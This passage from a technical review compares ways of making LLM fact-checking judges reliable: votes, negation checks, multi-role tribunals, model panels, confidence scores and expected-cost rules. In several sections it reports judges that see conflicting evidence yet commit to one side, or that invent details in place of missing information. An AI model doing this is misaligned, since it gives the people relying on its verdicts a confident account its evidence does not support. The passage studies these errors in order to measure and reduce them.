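Other tests give a wider range. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a judge with three labels for whether an AI agent admitted leaving work unfinished. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a check in which a judge called Luna graded the same answers twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* covers comparisons between pairs of good answers at the default temperature. In the test closest to entailment, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model to check claims against evidence and shuffled the passages between calls (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*).

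| Judge | Calls per item | How much the verdicts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (unfinished work) | 8 | A single verdict differed from the majority 2.3% of the time |
| Luna (graded answers) | 2 | 11 of 82 verdicts changed (13.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini (pairs of answers) | 50 | A single verdict differed from the majority 13.6% of the time |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (claims and evidence) | 5 | The five verdicts were not unanimous on 100 of 300 claims (33%) |

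These rates measure different things. Qwen's 33% includes items on which only one of the five verdicts differs, so it is higher than the rate at which a single verdict differs from the majority. Adding more calls can lower the share of unanimous items but cannot raise it. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, counts a claim as consistent if three runs agree, so its rates would probably be lower with more runs.

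A model can give the same verdict on repeated calls but cite different passages to support it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test in which several models each answered 70 prompts five times. Among prompts that got the same label all five times, the cited passages differed on as many as 30, depending on the model and the service running it. Anyone who gives the model's quotations to a human reviewer should therefore save the quotations from the run that produced the published verdict.

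### Majority votes

The simplest remedy is to call the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose the judge chooses between two labels and returns one of them with probability p on each call. The majority of five calls returns that label with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final verdict, which improves accuracy only when that answer is right. For example, the right verdict on the claim "The trial was run in Germany" may be *inconclusive*. If the judge returns *inconclusive* on 80% of calls and *false* on the rest, a vote of five raises its accuracy on this claim from 80% to 94%. If it returns *false* on 80% of calls and *inconclusive* on the rest, the vote lowers its accuracy from 20% to 6%.

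In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 calls, and 15 for the least stable questions. A judge as stable as the Opus one would need far fewer. At temperature zero, identical calls may vary too little for a vote to help much, which is a reason to shuffle the passages between calls.

### Asking about the claim and its negation

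Asking a second question, such as whether the claim's negation is true, can be more informative than repeating the first. If "Two patients died" is false, then "It is not the case that two patients died" must be true. If the reference leaves one open, it leaves the other open too. A judge that labels both statements true has made a mistake, unless the reference contradicts itself.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, built a procedure on this rule:

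1. Ask for a verdict on the claim and, in a separate call, on its negation.
2. If one is *true* and the other *false*, accept the verdict on the claim.
3. If either is *inconclusive*, ask about that statement again, with a prompt that allows *inconclusive* only when a specific fact is missing.
4. If only one is still *inconclusive*, rely on the other. A false negation makes the claim true.
5. If both are still *inconclusive*, ask two yes-or-no questions: whether the text entails the claim, and whether it entails the negation. Yes and no gives *true*, no and yes gives *false*, and two equal answers give *inconclusive*.
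6. If both statements come out *true*, or both *false*, ask the model which of its two verdicts to keep.

They tested it on 204 questions from FOLIO, a set of short logic problems, using the versions written as logical formulas. The gold label was *inconclusive* for 69 of them.

| | GPT-5.2, one call | GPT-5.2, procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | Claude Sonnet 4.5, procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
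| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| True or false questions left inconclusive | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| Inconclusive questions given a decided verdict | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Average calls | 1 | 4.36 | 1 | 4.91 |

Most of the gain comes from questions that the models had wrongly left open. For Claude, the procedure also produced eight more decided verdicts on questions that should have stayed open. This risk is predictable, because steps 3 to 5 all give the model another chance to decide.

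The comparison probably overstates the procedure's benefit. The prompts did not allow written reasoning, which may explain Claude's low starting score, and Huang and colleagues did not compare the procedure with a vote that used the same number of calls. Formulas are also easy to negate, because a program can put "not" in front of them. In ordinary English, "Treatment did not cut relapse by a third" could suggest that relapse fell by some other amount. It is safest to put "It is not the case that" before the whole claim.

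The procedure also assumes that the reference is consistent. If its passages disagree about whether anyone died, two *true* verdicts would correctly describe the text, but step 6 would make the model drop one and hide the conflict.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) keep that outcome in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They ask a model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it, so there are four possible pairs of answers.

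| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | The model lacks the knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | The model contradicts itself |

The models were given no reference text, so they had to rely on what they learned in training. Allen and colleagues used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, half of them with wrong answers, and compared the two-question method with a single true-or-false question. Across six models, asking two questions raised macro F1 by about 6 points but gave a definite verdict on only 54% of the pairs. The single question had to decide every pair, while the two questions were scored only on the pairs they decided, so some of the gain may come from leaving out hard pairs.

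Models failed to decide in very different ways. On one benchmark, with prompts that asked for reasoning but gave no examples, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the statements and almost never did neither. The Claude models did both for 20% of the statements and neither for 30%. The GPT result suggests that a model tends to find whichever it is asked to find, support or refutation, even for the same statement.

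The four outcomes would suit a judge that has a reference. The judge would answer whether the reference supports the claim and then whether it contradicts the claim, applying the two thresholds from the definition of the labels one at a time. Two noes would mean *inconclusive*, while two yeses would suggest that the reference contradicts itself or that the judge made an error. Neither study tested this on ordinary reference texts.

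### Votes, roles and size on the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues compared three ways to use more computation on a claim: a vote, a procedure with several roles, and a larger model. They used 300 real-world claims from the *AVeriTeC* dataset, of which 105 were labelled *supported*, 105 *refuted*, 45 *not enough information* and 45 *conflicting evidence*.

Every method received the same passages for a claim and could not search for more. Most claims came with eight passages. Some were the questions and answers that *AVeriTeC*'s annotators had written for the claim, and the rest were on related topics and came from other claims. All the models were open-weight and ran with reasoning mode switched off.

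The vote put the same question to Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, five times with the passages in a different order. The multi-role procedure, which the researchers call a Tribunal, works in stages:

1. An advocate looks for the strongest case that the passages support and backs it with quotations. A challenger separately looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Either may argue that the claim is true or that it is false.
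2. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the passages.
3. An auditor reads the remaining quotations, without knowing what each was meant to prove, and decides whether they establish the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. The program keeps a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the original argument and the finding passes further checks, such as whether dates match.
5. If the surviving findings all point one way, the program returns that verdict. If they point both ways it returns *conflicting*, and if none survive it abstains, which counts as *not enough information*.

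The table gives the results. "Decided" here includes the few verdicts of *conflicting*.

| Method | Correct of 300 | Decided | Decided verdicts that were correct | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |
| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 | 59 |
| Nemotron 30B judge | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 | 18 |
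| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |

The larger Qwen judge (27B) did worse than the smaller one (9B) because it declined to decide so often. It answered *not enough information* 151 times, compared with 93 for the 9B judge, and recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. When it did decide, it was right slightly more often. Balanced accuracy was also lower for the 27B judge, at 50% compared with 57%, so the mix of labels doesn't explain the gap.

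Some of these errors are disputable. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge labelled the claim supported, as the annotators had, and treated the missing names as a minor gap. The 27B judge answered *not enough information*. This followed the prompt more closely, since the prompt required evidence for the whole claim, but it was scored as an error because it differed from the annotators' label.

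Voting judged 10 more claims correctly than the single judge, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). It corrected 17 of the single judge's errors and introduced 7 new ones, so changing only the order of the passages altered correctness on 8% of claims. The gain may not carry over to other settings. In an earlier test by the same researchers, with passages retrieved from web pages, a vote of eight calls was right on 48 of 100 claims and a single call was right on 50.

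When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was about as accurate as the single judge, but it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had got right. Its checks were sometimes too strict. For the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges correctly answered *refuted*. The Tribunal abstained whichever models filled its roles, because a rule required the claim to state the period being compared.

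The Tribunal worked better as a second opinion on the 9B judge's verdicts. When the Tribunal reached a decided verdict, that verdict replaced the judge's. Otherwise, the judge's verdict stood. This combination got 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote, and used about 21,000 tokens per claim. The replacements also turned seven correct verdicts into wrong ones.

Pavlíček and colleagues then varied the models in the roles and found that the auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models argued the case. Changing only the auditor's size lowered this agreement to 72% to 75%. Neither a larger auditor nor one from another model family made the decided verdicts more accurate. The Tribunal therefore behaved much like a second judge that reads a few quotations at a time.

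### Removing the evidence

In another test, the researchers removed the annotators' passages, leaving only passages written for other claims. A judge that relies on its reference should then almost always answer *not enough information*.

| Method | Decided of 300 | Decided verdicts that matched the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 43 (14%) | 27 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 21 (7%) | 17 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 38 (13%) | 28 |
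| Tribunal, Qwen 9B with a 27B auditor | 25 (8%) | 19 |

Some of these verdicts are justified, because a passage written for one claim can bear on another. The models may also have answered from outside knowledge, which would explain why most verdicts matched the gold label. But other verdicts had no basis. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. The 9B Tribunal returned *refuted* on the grounds that the claim came from a prank website. The program's check could not catch this error because the quotation was genuine.

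Anyone with a working judge can easily repeat the test by pairing each claim with passages from other claims and counting the decided verdicts. The results are most useful alongside results with the right evidence, because a judge that rarely decides anything can do well on the test.

The study used only one dataset, with passages that annotators had written as tidy answers, so real web pages would be harder to read. The researchers compressed all the models to four-bit precision. They had developed the prompts with the 9B model, which may have favoured it. They ran each method once, and 300 claims are too few to detect differences smaller than about four to eight points, depending on the comparison. The result shows that a larger model isn't automatically a better judge, but not that small models are better. Leading models with reasoning switched on could behave differently.

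### Panels of different models

A vote among different models should correct more mistakes than repeated votes by one model, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on the three entailment labels with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gold label for each item was the most common answer among 100 people.

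On 1,000 MultiNLI items, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On 1,000 items from the Stanford corpus, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. Finding the best judge requires gold labels, so a researcher without any couldn't choose it this way. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's MultiNLI score by only 0.2 points.

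Kohli measures the overlap in errors with a formula from survey statistics,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and k judges count as k. If all judges err on exactly the same items, φ is 1 and they count as one. On MultiNLI φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

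Choosing models from different companies helped little. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pavlíček and colleagues likewise found that the errors of their 27B Qwen judge resembled those of the Gemma judge more than those of the smaller Qwen. In Kohli's test, asking for written reasoning made the errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten open-weight judges of paired answers, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

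Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where a judge's "error" may be a reasonable reading. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

### Agreement without accuracy

All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict on 319 MultiNLI items. Using those verdicts as gold labels would have mislabelled 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently.

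A single model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, such as with the options reordered or the question paraphrased, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version. The two models also shared more than three times as many of these consistent errors as expected by chance.

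These were exam questions with no claim to check against a text, but the same reason applies to entailment. Repetition exposes errors that vary from call to call, but a judge that treats missing information as contradiction, as GPT-4o did with the partial list of Dostoevsky's works, may well do so on every call, and other models may make the same error.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge dissented. Having a person check those items would be a good use of their time, but the remaining items would still contain errors, and people would have to check a sample of them to estimate how many.

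### Confidence from a single call

Repeated calls are expensive, so some researchers look for signs of uncertainty in a single answer. Some services report the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, and a low probability for the verdict might signal an error.

In practice, this signal can be useless. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, found that when GPT-4.1 mini wrote its verdict in a JSON field, the verdict's probability was above 0.999 at least 99% of the time. The model has already written its analysis by then, which nearly determines the verdict. For three Qwen models, the probabilities were often higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Anthropic did not offer these probabilities as of March 2026.

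VERDI reads the judge's written checks instead. The prompt tells the judge to list the separate claims in a text, check each against the source and then give an overall verdict. A program computes three scores from the result:

- **Alignment:** the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict.
- **Margin:** the share of the separate claims that fall on the majority side.
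- **Grounding:** the share of the judge's quotations that appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

It also counts words, hedges such as "however", negations and quotations. A simple statistical model, trained on verdicts that people have marked right or wrong, turns these seven numbers into a confidence score.

The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a correct verdict gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

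| Judge and method | News summaries | FEVER | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, word probability | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, VERDI | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, VERDI | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

VERDI also did at least as well as comparing five sampled answers. It scored 0.74 against 0.58 on the same 500 FEVER items, and the two methods scored nearly the same on 500 news summaries. On three kinds of check from the researchers' own company, flagging 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts for human review caught 71% to 88% of its errors.

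Much of VERDI's signal is fairly crude. On FEVER, the four counts alone reached 0.69, compared with 0.75 for all seven numbers in the same test. VERDI also misses errors in which the reasoning is wrong but internally consistent. In 59% of GPT-4.1 mini's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the wrong verdict.

The scores may also mislead when one false part makes a whole claim false. For the claim "The trial enrolled 412 adults at nine hospitals, and two of them died", a judge might correctly find two parts supported and one contradicted, and answer *false*. Only one of its three conclusions agrees with that verdict, so the alignment score would be low even though the judgement is correct. All three public tests used two labels, so they did not measure how well the method identifies wrong *inconclusive* verdicts.

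Probabilities can still be useful when a model is built to produce them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests Jev, which returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes, its verdict changed on about 3% of the items in one dataset, and all of those items had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An average probability near 0.5 was therefore a sign that a verdict might change, although a stable verdict could still be wrong.

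### Comparing the costs

The table compares each method with a single call to the same judge, except for the larger model, which it compares with a single call to the 9B judge. The gains come from different tasks and measures, so only the first four rows are directly comparable.

| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 5.0 times the tokens | 3.3 points more accurate |
| Judge with Tribunal replacements | 5.6 times the tokens | 3.0 points more accurate |
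| Tribunal alone | 4.6 times the tokens | 7.3 points less accurate |
| 27B judge in place of 9B | Same tokens, 2.7 times as long | 10.0 points less accurate |
| Claim and negation, with follow-up questions | 4.4 to 4.9 calls | 4.4 to 6.8 points more accurate |
| Separate questions on verifying and refuting | About twice the tokens | Macro F1 6 points higher, on 54% of items |
| VERDI | No extra calls, but needs labelled examples | Same verdicts, with a confidence score |

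Repeating every call in a large evaluation is hard to justify if the aim is an overall rate. In the test of agents' unfinished work, each case had eight verdicts, and changing which one was used moved every main rate by less than one percentage point. Repetition matters more when individual verdicts have consequences, such as a rejected citation.

A sample of claims is enough to measure how much the verdicts vary between calls. If there are 10,000 claims, judging 200 of them five times each instead of once adds 800 calls, or 8%, and shows how often the verdict changes. Sending the same 200 claims once more with passages from other claims adds another 2% and shows how often the judge gives a conclusive verdict without relevant evidence.

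## When judges say inconclusive too often or too rarely

A judge should answer *inconclusive* when the reference leaves the claim open, but it may also give that answer by mistake when the reference settles the claim. If the reference reports that 412 adults took part in a trial but doesn't give the location, *inconclusive* is the right verdict on "The trial was run in Germany" and the wrong one on "More than 400 adults took part".

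*Inconclusive* is an answer about the reference, so it can be right or wrong like any other label. Two error rates show whether a judge uses it too often or too rarely. The needless inconclusive rate is the share of claims with a gold label of true or false that the judge labels inconclusive. The overcommitment rate, a term adapted from Xu, is the share of gold-inconclusive claims that the judge labels true or false. Judge A from the first section has a needless inconclusive rate of 0% and an overcommitment rate of 100%. For Judge B, the rates are 13% (12 of 90) and 20% (2 of 10).

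A refusal to decide needs an output separate from *inconclusive* because it describes the judge, not the reference. Xu's system has a *no-commit* output that withholds the verdict so that a person can review the claim or a program can search again. A refusal should not count as correct, even if the gold label is *inconclusive*. Instead, it lowers the share of claims the judge covers, and accuracy is calculated only on the claims it decides.

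Counting refusals as *inconclusive* can make a judge look more careful than it is. Two of Xu's requests to Claude Sonnet 5 produced no usable verdict, and Xu scored them as if the model had declined to pick a side. Neither claim had a gold label of true or false, so both failures lowered the model's overcommitment rate. Two failures in 285 requests make little difference, but frequent failures would lower the rate much more. If a judge has no output for refusals, the "runner_up" field in the prompt above is a rough substitute because it marks ties.

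### Adding an "Unknown" option

Offering a third option can make a model leave many more questions undecided. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models a list of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They then repeated the questions with *Unknown* as a third option. Every question had a definite answer, so *Unknown* was always wrong.

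Half of the 1,000 questions came from FLD, a set of artificial logic problems with proofs of up to 20 steps. The other half came from FOLIO, whose proofs are shorter and in ordinary English. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy with *Unknown* added | Answered *Unknown* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 nano | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
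| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 nano | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models answered *Unknown* 34.5% of the time. Adding *Unknown* to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The models' use of *Unknown* depended on the problem. They chose it 85.1% of the time on 600 other problems whose facts do leave the conclusion open. They also chose it more often when the proof was longer.

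Ling and colleagues then varied the prompt and the settings to find out what triggers the answer.

| Change | Largest effect on the share of *Unknown* answers |
|---|---|
| Letters A, B and C instead of words | 6.3 points |
| "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" instead of "Unknown" | No significant change |
| "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" | 6.2 points |
| *Unknown* listed first or second instead of third | 4.1 points |
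| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | 7.4 points |

They conclude that adding the extra option triggers the effect, whatever the option is called. The test doesn't establish this, because even the "Triangular" prompt still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined (or "uncertain", for FOLIO), so a model could infer what the odd word stood for. In one response, the model chose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The test does show that renaming the label won't remove the effect.

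Training and size had more influence. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. At the two smallest sizes, the tuned versions answered *Unknown* more often than the untuned ones, but this difference had mostly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three models in the main test are all lightweight, so the effect may be smaller in a large judge. They also ran on a partner company's servers, and Ling and colleagues report that performance there differs greatly from that of the public versions.

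### How much of this comes from the prompt

To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues returned to the questions that had received *Unknown* and made the models choose between true and false. They got 66.1% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share α of these questions and guesses the rest, then

0.661 = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 0.32.

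The researchers also ran an NLI classifier on the reasoning before each *Unknown*, and it found the correct answer there in 40.6% of cases. They therefore attribute between 32% and 41% of the *Unknown* answers to the prompt. The higher figure has little support, because the classifier found the opposite answer almost as often (37.4%).

The 32% depends on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that was 66% sure of every answer would also get 66% right, without fully knowing any of them. The follow-up prompt may also have helped, since it told the models to pay more attention and told them the question could be "reasoned out".

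The fall in accuracy also overstates the harm of offering *Unknown*, because a model that must choose between two options gets half of its guesses right. By the researchers' formula, the models chose *Unknown* on about 11% of all questions (0.32 × 34.5%) when they could have answered correctly without guessing. Guessing on the other *Unknown* questions would have added about 12 points of accuracy, so lost lucky guesses account for roughly half of the fall.

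One of Ling and colleagues' examples is open to dispute. The facts imply that Jack is human and say that he is "either a human or a phone". The conclusion, that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, has the gold label *false*, which is correct only if he can't be both human and a phone. GPT-5.4 nano reasoned that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered *uncertain*. They say this reasoning had reached the answer *false*, but showing that a claim doesn't follow from the facts is a reason to call it *inconclusive*.

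### Over-use and under-use in fact-checking

Debate can also push a judge towards neutral verdicts. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for a claim, another argue against it, and a third, the moderator, give the verdict. They tested this system, DebateCV, on 500 *AVeriTeC* claims with retrieved evidence, using Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator. The last two columns give the false positive rates for the two neutral labels.

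| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly *not enough evidence* | Wrongly *conflicting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The untrained moderator was more accurate than the single model but gave about twice as many unwarranted neutral verdicts. He et al. suggest that it tended to agree with both debaters. They then trained it on debates about 3,068 other claims with known verdicts, which removed most of the unwarranted neutral verdicts.

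The training may have taught the moderator to avoid the neutral labels, which are rare in this dataset. According to Xu, 35 of the 500 claims have the gold label *not enough evidence* and 38 *conflicting*, so a judge that never used either could reach 85% accuracy. The trained moderator also scored 65% when the researchers gave it and the debaters no evidence. At most 73 of those 325 correct verdicts were neutral, so it returned *supported* or *refuted* for at least half of the claims despite having no evidence.

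Without training of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the inconclusive label much more often. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked it to check the same 500 claims from memory, and it answered *not enough evidence* for 235 of them (47%). A system built on the same model that also searched for evidence gave that answer for only 12.

Whether 47% is too high depends on the task. Bakke and Heggelund wanted the model to use what it knew, so some of the 235 inconclusive answers may have been unnecessary. A judge restricted to a reference should have answered "inconclusive" all 500 times if the reference was empty. With evidence, 12 inconclusive answers seems too few, because even if all 12 were right, the system would have found only about a third of the 35 claims that people labeled inconclusive.

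A judge can also use the label about as often as it should but on the wrong claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, along with three to nine summaries of the site's articles. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts. The prompt told the models to answer *not enough information* if none of the summaries was relevant.

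The search found the matching article for 97% of claims, so by the researchers' definition only 3% called for the label. The models typically used it on fewer than 10% of claims, but both precision and recall were low. A model that used it on 9% could have a precision of at most one third. Accuracy on whether to use the label was still high, because nearly every claim came with the right summary. (The definition is rough, since a summary of another article may settle a claim that politicians often repeat.)

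The models responded somewhat to failed searches. The search missed the matching article more often for claims that PolitiFact rates "Pants on Fire", its worst rating, and the models labelled those claims inconclusive nearly twice as often as other claims.

More recent models still choose *supports* or *refutes* too often when the evidence is missing or mixed. Xu gave four judges the evidence that *AVeriTeC*'s annotators had collected and counted how often each chose one of these labels for claims with a neutral gold label.

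| Judge | 35 claims with insufficient evidence | 150 claims with conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.0% | 21.3% |

The prompt explained the *conflicting* label at length and gave three examples. When Xu used a prompt that only named the four labels, the judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Clear instructions therefore helped a good deal, but the judges still made many errors.

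The judges had often detected the conflict in the evidence. In a separate call, Xu asked whether the evidence contained material both for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations from both sides, for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had ruled for or against the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Xu had turned reasoning off or to a minimum, so these models might do better with more reasoning.

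Other studies also found too few neutral answers. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the right answer from clinical questions and offered *insufficient information* as an option. Even the better models chose it less than 40% of the time. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested models as investigators and found large differences between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash overstated its conclusion in 55% of 64 cases, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 5%.

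### How reasoning training affects declining to answer

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to decline to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as maths problems with necessary information deleted. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even though s1.1, for example, was more accurate than Qwen on answerable maths and science questions.

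s1.1 was more accurate when it reasoned for longer, but it declined to answer no more often on one maths dataset and less often on another. Its reasoning often contained doubts but still ended in a definite answer, or included made-up details in place of the missing information. This resembles Xu's finding that judges can detect a conflict and still pick a side.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested models saved at successive stages of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made the models decline to answer less often. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to answer even when they shouldn't. Ling and colleagues' measurements inside the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model are consistent with this. Adding *Unknown* to the prompt sharply raised the model's score for that word in a version trained on example answers, but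 hardly at all in one trained only by reinforcement learning.

The comparison covers only two pairs of models, both from early 2025 or before, and results for OpenAI's o1 with different amounts of reasoning were mixed. A prompt that listed the situations in which to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with no significant loss of precision. Anyone who switches a judge to a reasoning model should therefore recheck its overcommitment rate, even if its accuracy improves.

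### Choosing the verdict with the lowest expected cost

Sometimes the inconclusive label is under-used because of the rule that turns a model's scores into a verdict. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a small NLI classifier gave a verdict of support or contradiction to 978 of 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. For one of them, it had put 97% of the probability on *neutral*, but the program compared only the scores for support and contradiction. Support scored slightly higher, so the verdict was *support*.

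A better rule uses all three probabilities and a penalty for each kind of error. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.55 to *true*, 0.05 to *false* and 0.40 to *inconclusive*. Each number is the probability that the label is correct, so the three add up to 1, unlike the degrees of support used earlier to define the labels. Suppose also that the penalty is 3 for answering *true* or *false* when the correct label is *inconclusive*, 5 for confusing *true* with *false*, and 1 for answering *inconclusive* when the correct label is *true* or *false*.

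| Verdict | Cost if the right label is true / false / inconclusive | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 / 5 / 3 | 0.05 × 5 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.45 |
| False | 5 / 0 / 3 | 0.55 × 5 + 0.40 × 3 = 3.95 |
| Inconclusive | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.60 |

*True* is the likeliest label, but *inconclusive* has the lowest expected cost.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for *true*. Write p_T, p_F and p_I for the three probabilities. *True* is cheaper than *inconclusive* if

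5p_F + 3p_I < p_T + p_F.

Since p_I = 1 − p_T − p_F, this becomes

p_T > (3 + p_F) / 4.

Here *true* would need a probability above 0.7625. For other costs, let o be the cost of deciding an open claim, x the cost of confusing true with false and n the cost of a needless *inconclusive*. The condition is then

p_T > [o + (x − o − n)p_F] / (o + n).

Swapping p_T and p_F gives the threshold for *false*. If both verdicts pass, the likelier one is cheaper.

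The right penalty for each kind of error depends on what happens after the verdict. If every *inconclusive* sends a lawyer to look for another source, a needless one wastes the lawyer's time and should carry a high penalty. In this example, *true* becomes the better verdict once the penalty for a needless *inconclusive* exceeds about 2.4 (1.45 / 0.60). If all errors carry the same penalty, the best verdict is the most likely label. Choosing a judge on accuracy alone therefore assumes that all errors are equally bad.

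When Ling and colleagues made the models answer the questions they had marked *Unknown*, the models got 34% of them wrong. With a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer and 1 for each *Unknown*, answering gives an average penalty of about 1.70 per question. The models therefore did better to leave the whole group of questions open than to answer them all, even though every question had an answer.

Refusing to answer can be a fourth choice with a fixed loss. If having a person check the claim has a loss of 0.50 and *inconclusive* has a loss of 0.60, the judge should refuse. The idea comes from a rule C. K. Chow proposed for character recognition in 1957, in which a system declines to answer when no label is probable enough.

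The rule needs accurate probabilities. The VERDI tests showed that the probability of the verdict word is of little use here. Researchers can instead take claims that people have labelled, group them by the judge's verdict and stated confidence, and count the human labels in each group. Suppose the judge answered *true* with a confidence of 0.7 on 200 claims, of which people labelled 110 true, 10 false and 80 inconclusive. These shares (55%, 5% and 40%) are the probabilities in the example. Keeping all 200 verdicts would give a total penalty of 290, and changing them all to *inconclusive* would give 120.

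### Accuracy and the share of claims decided

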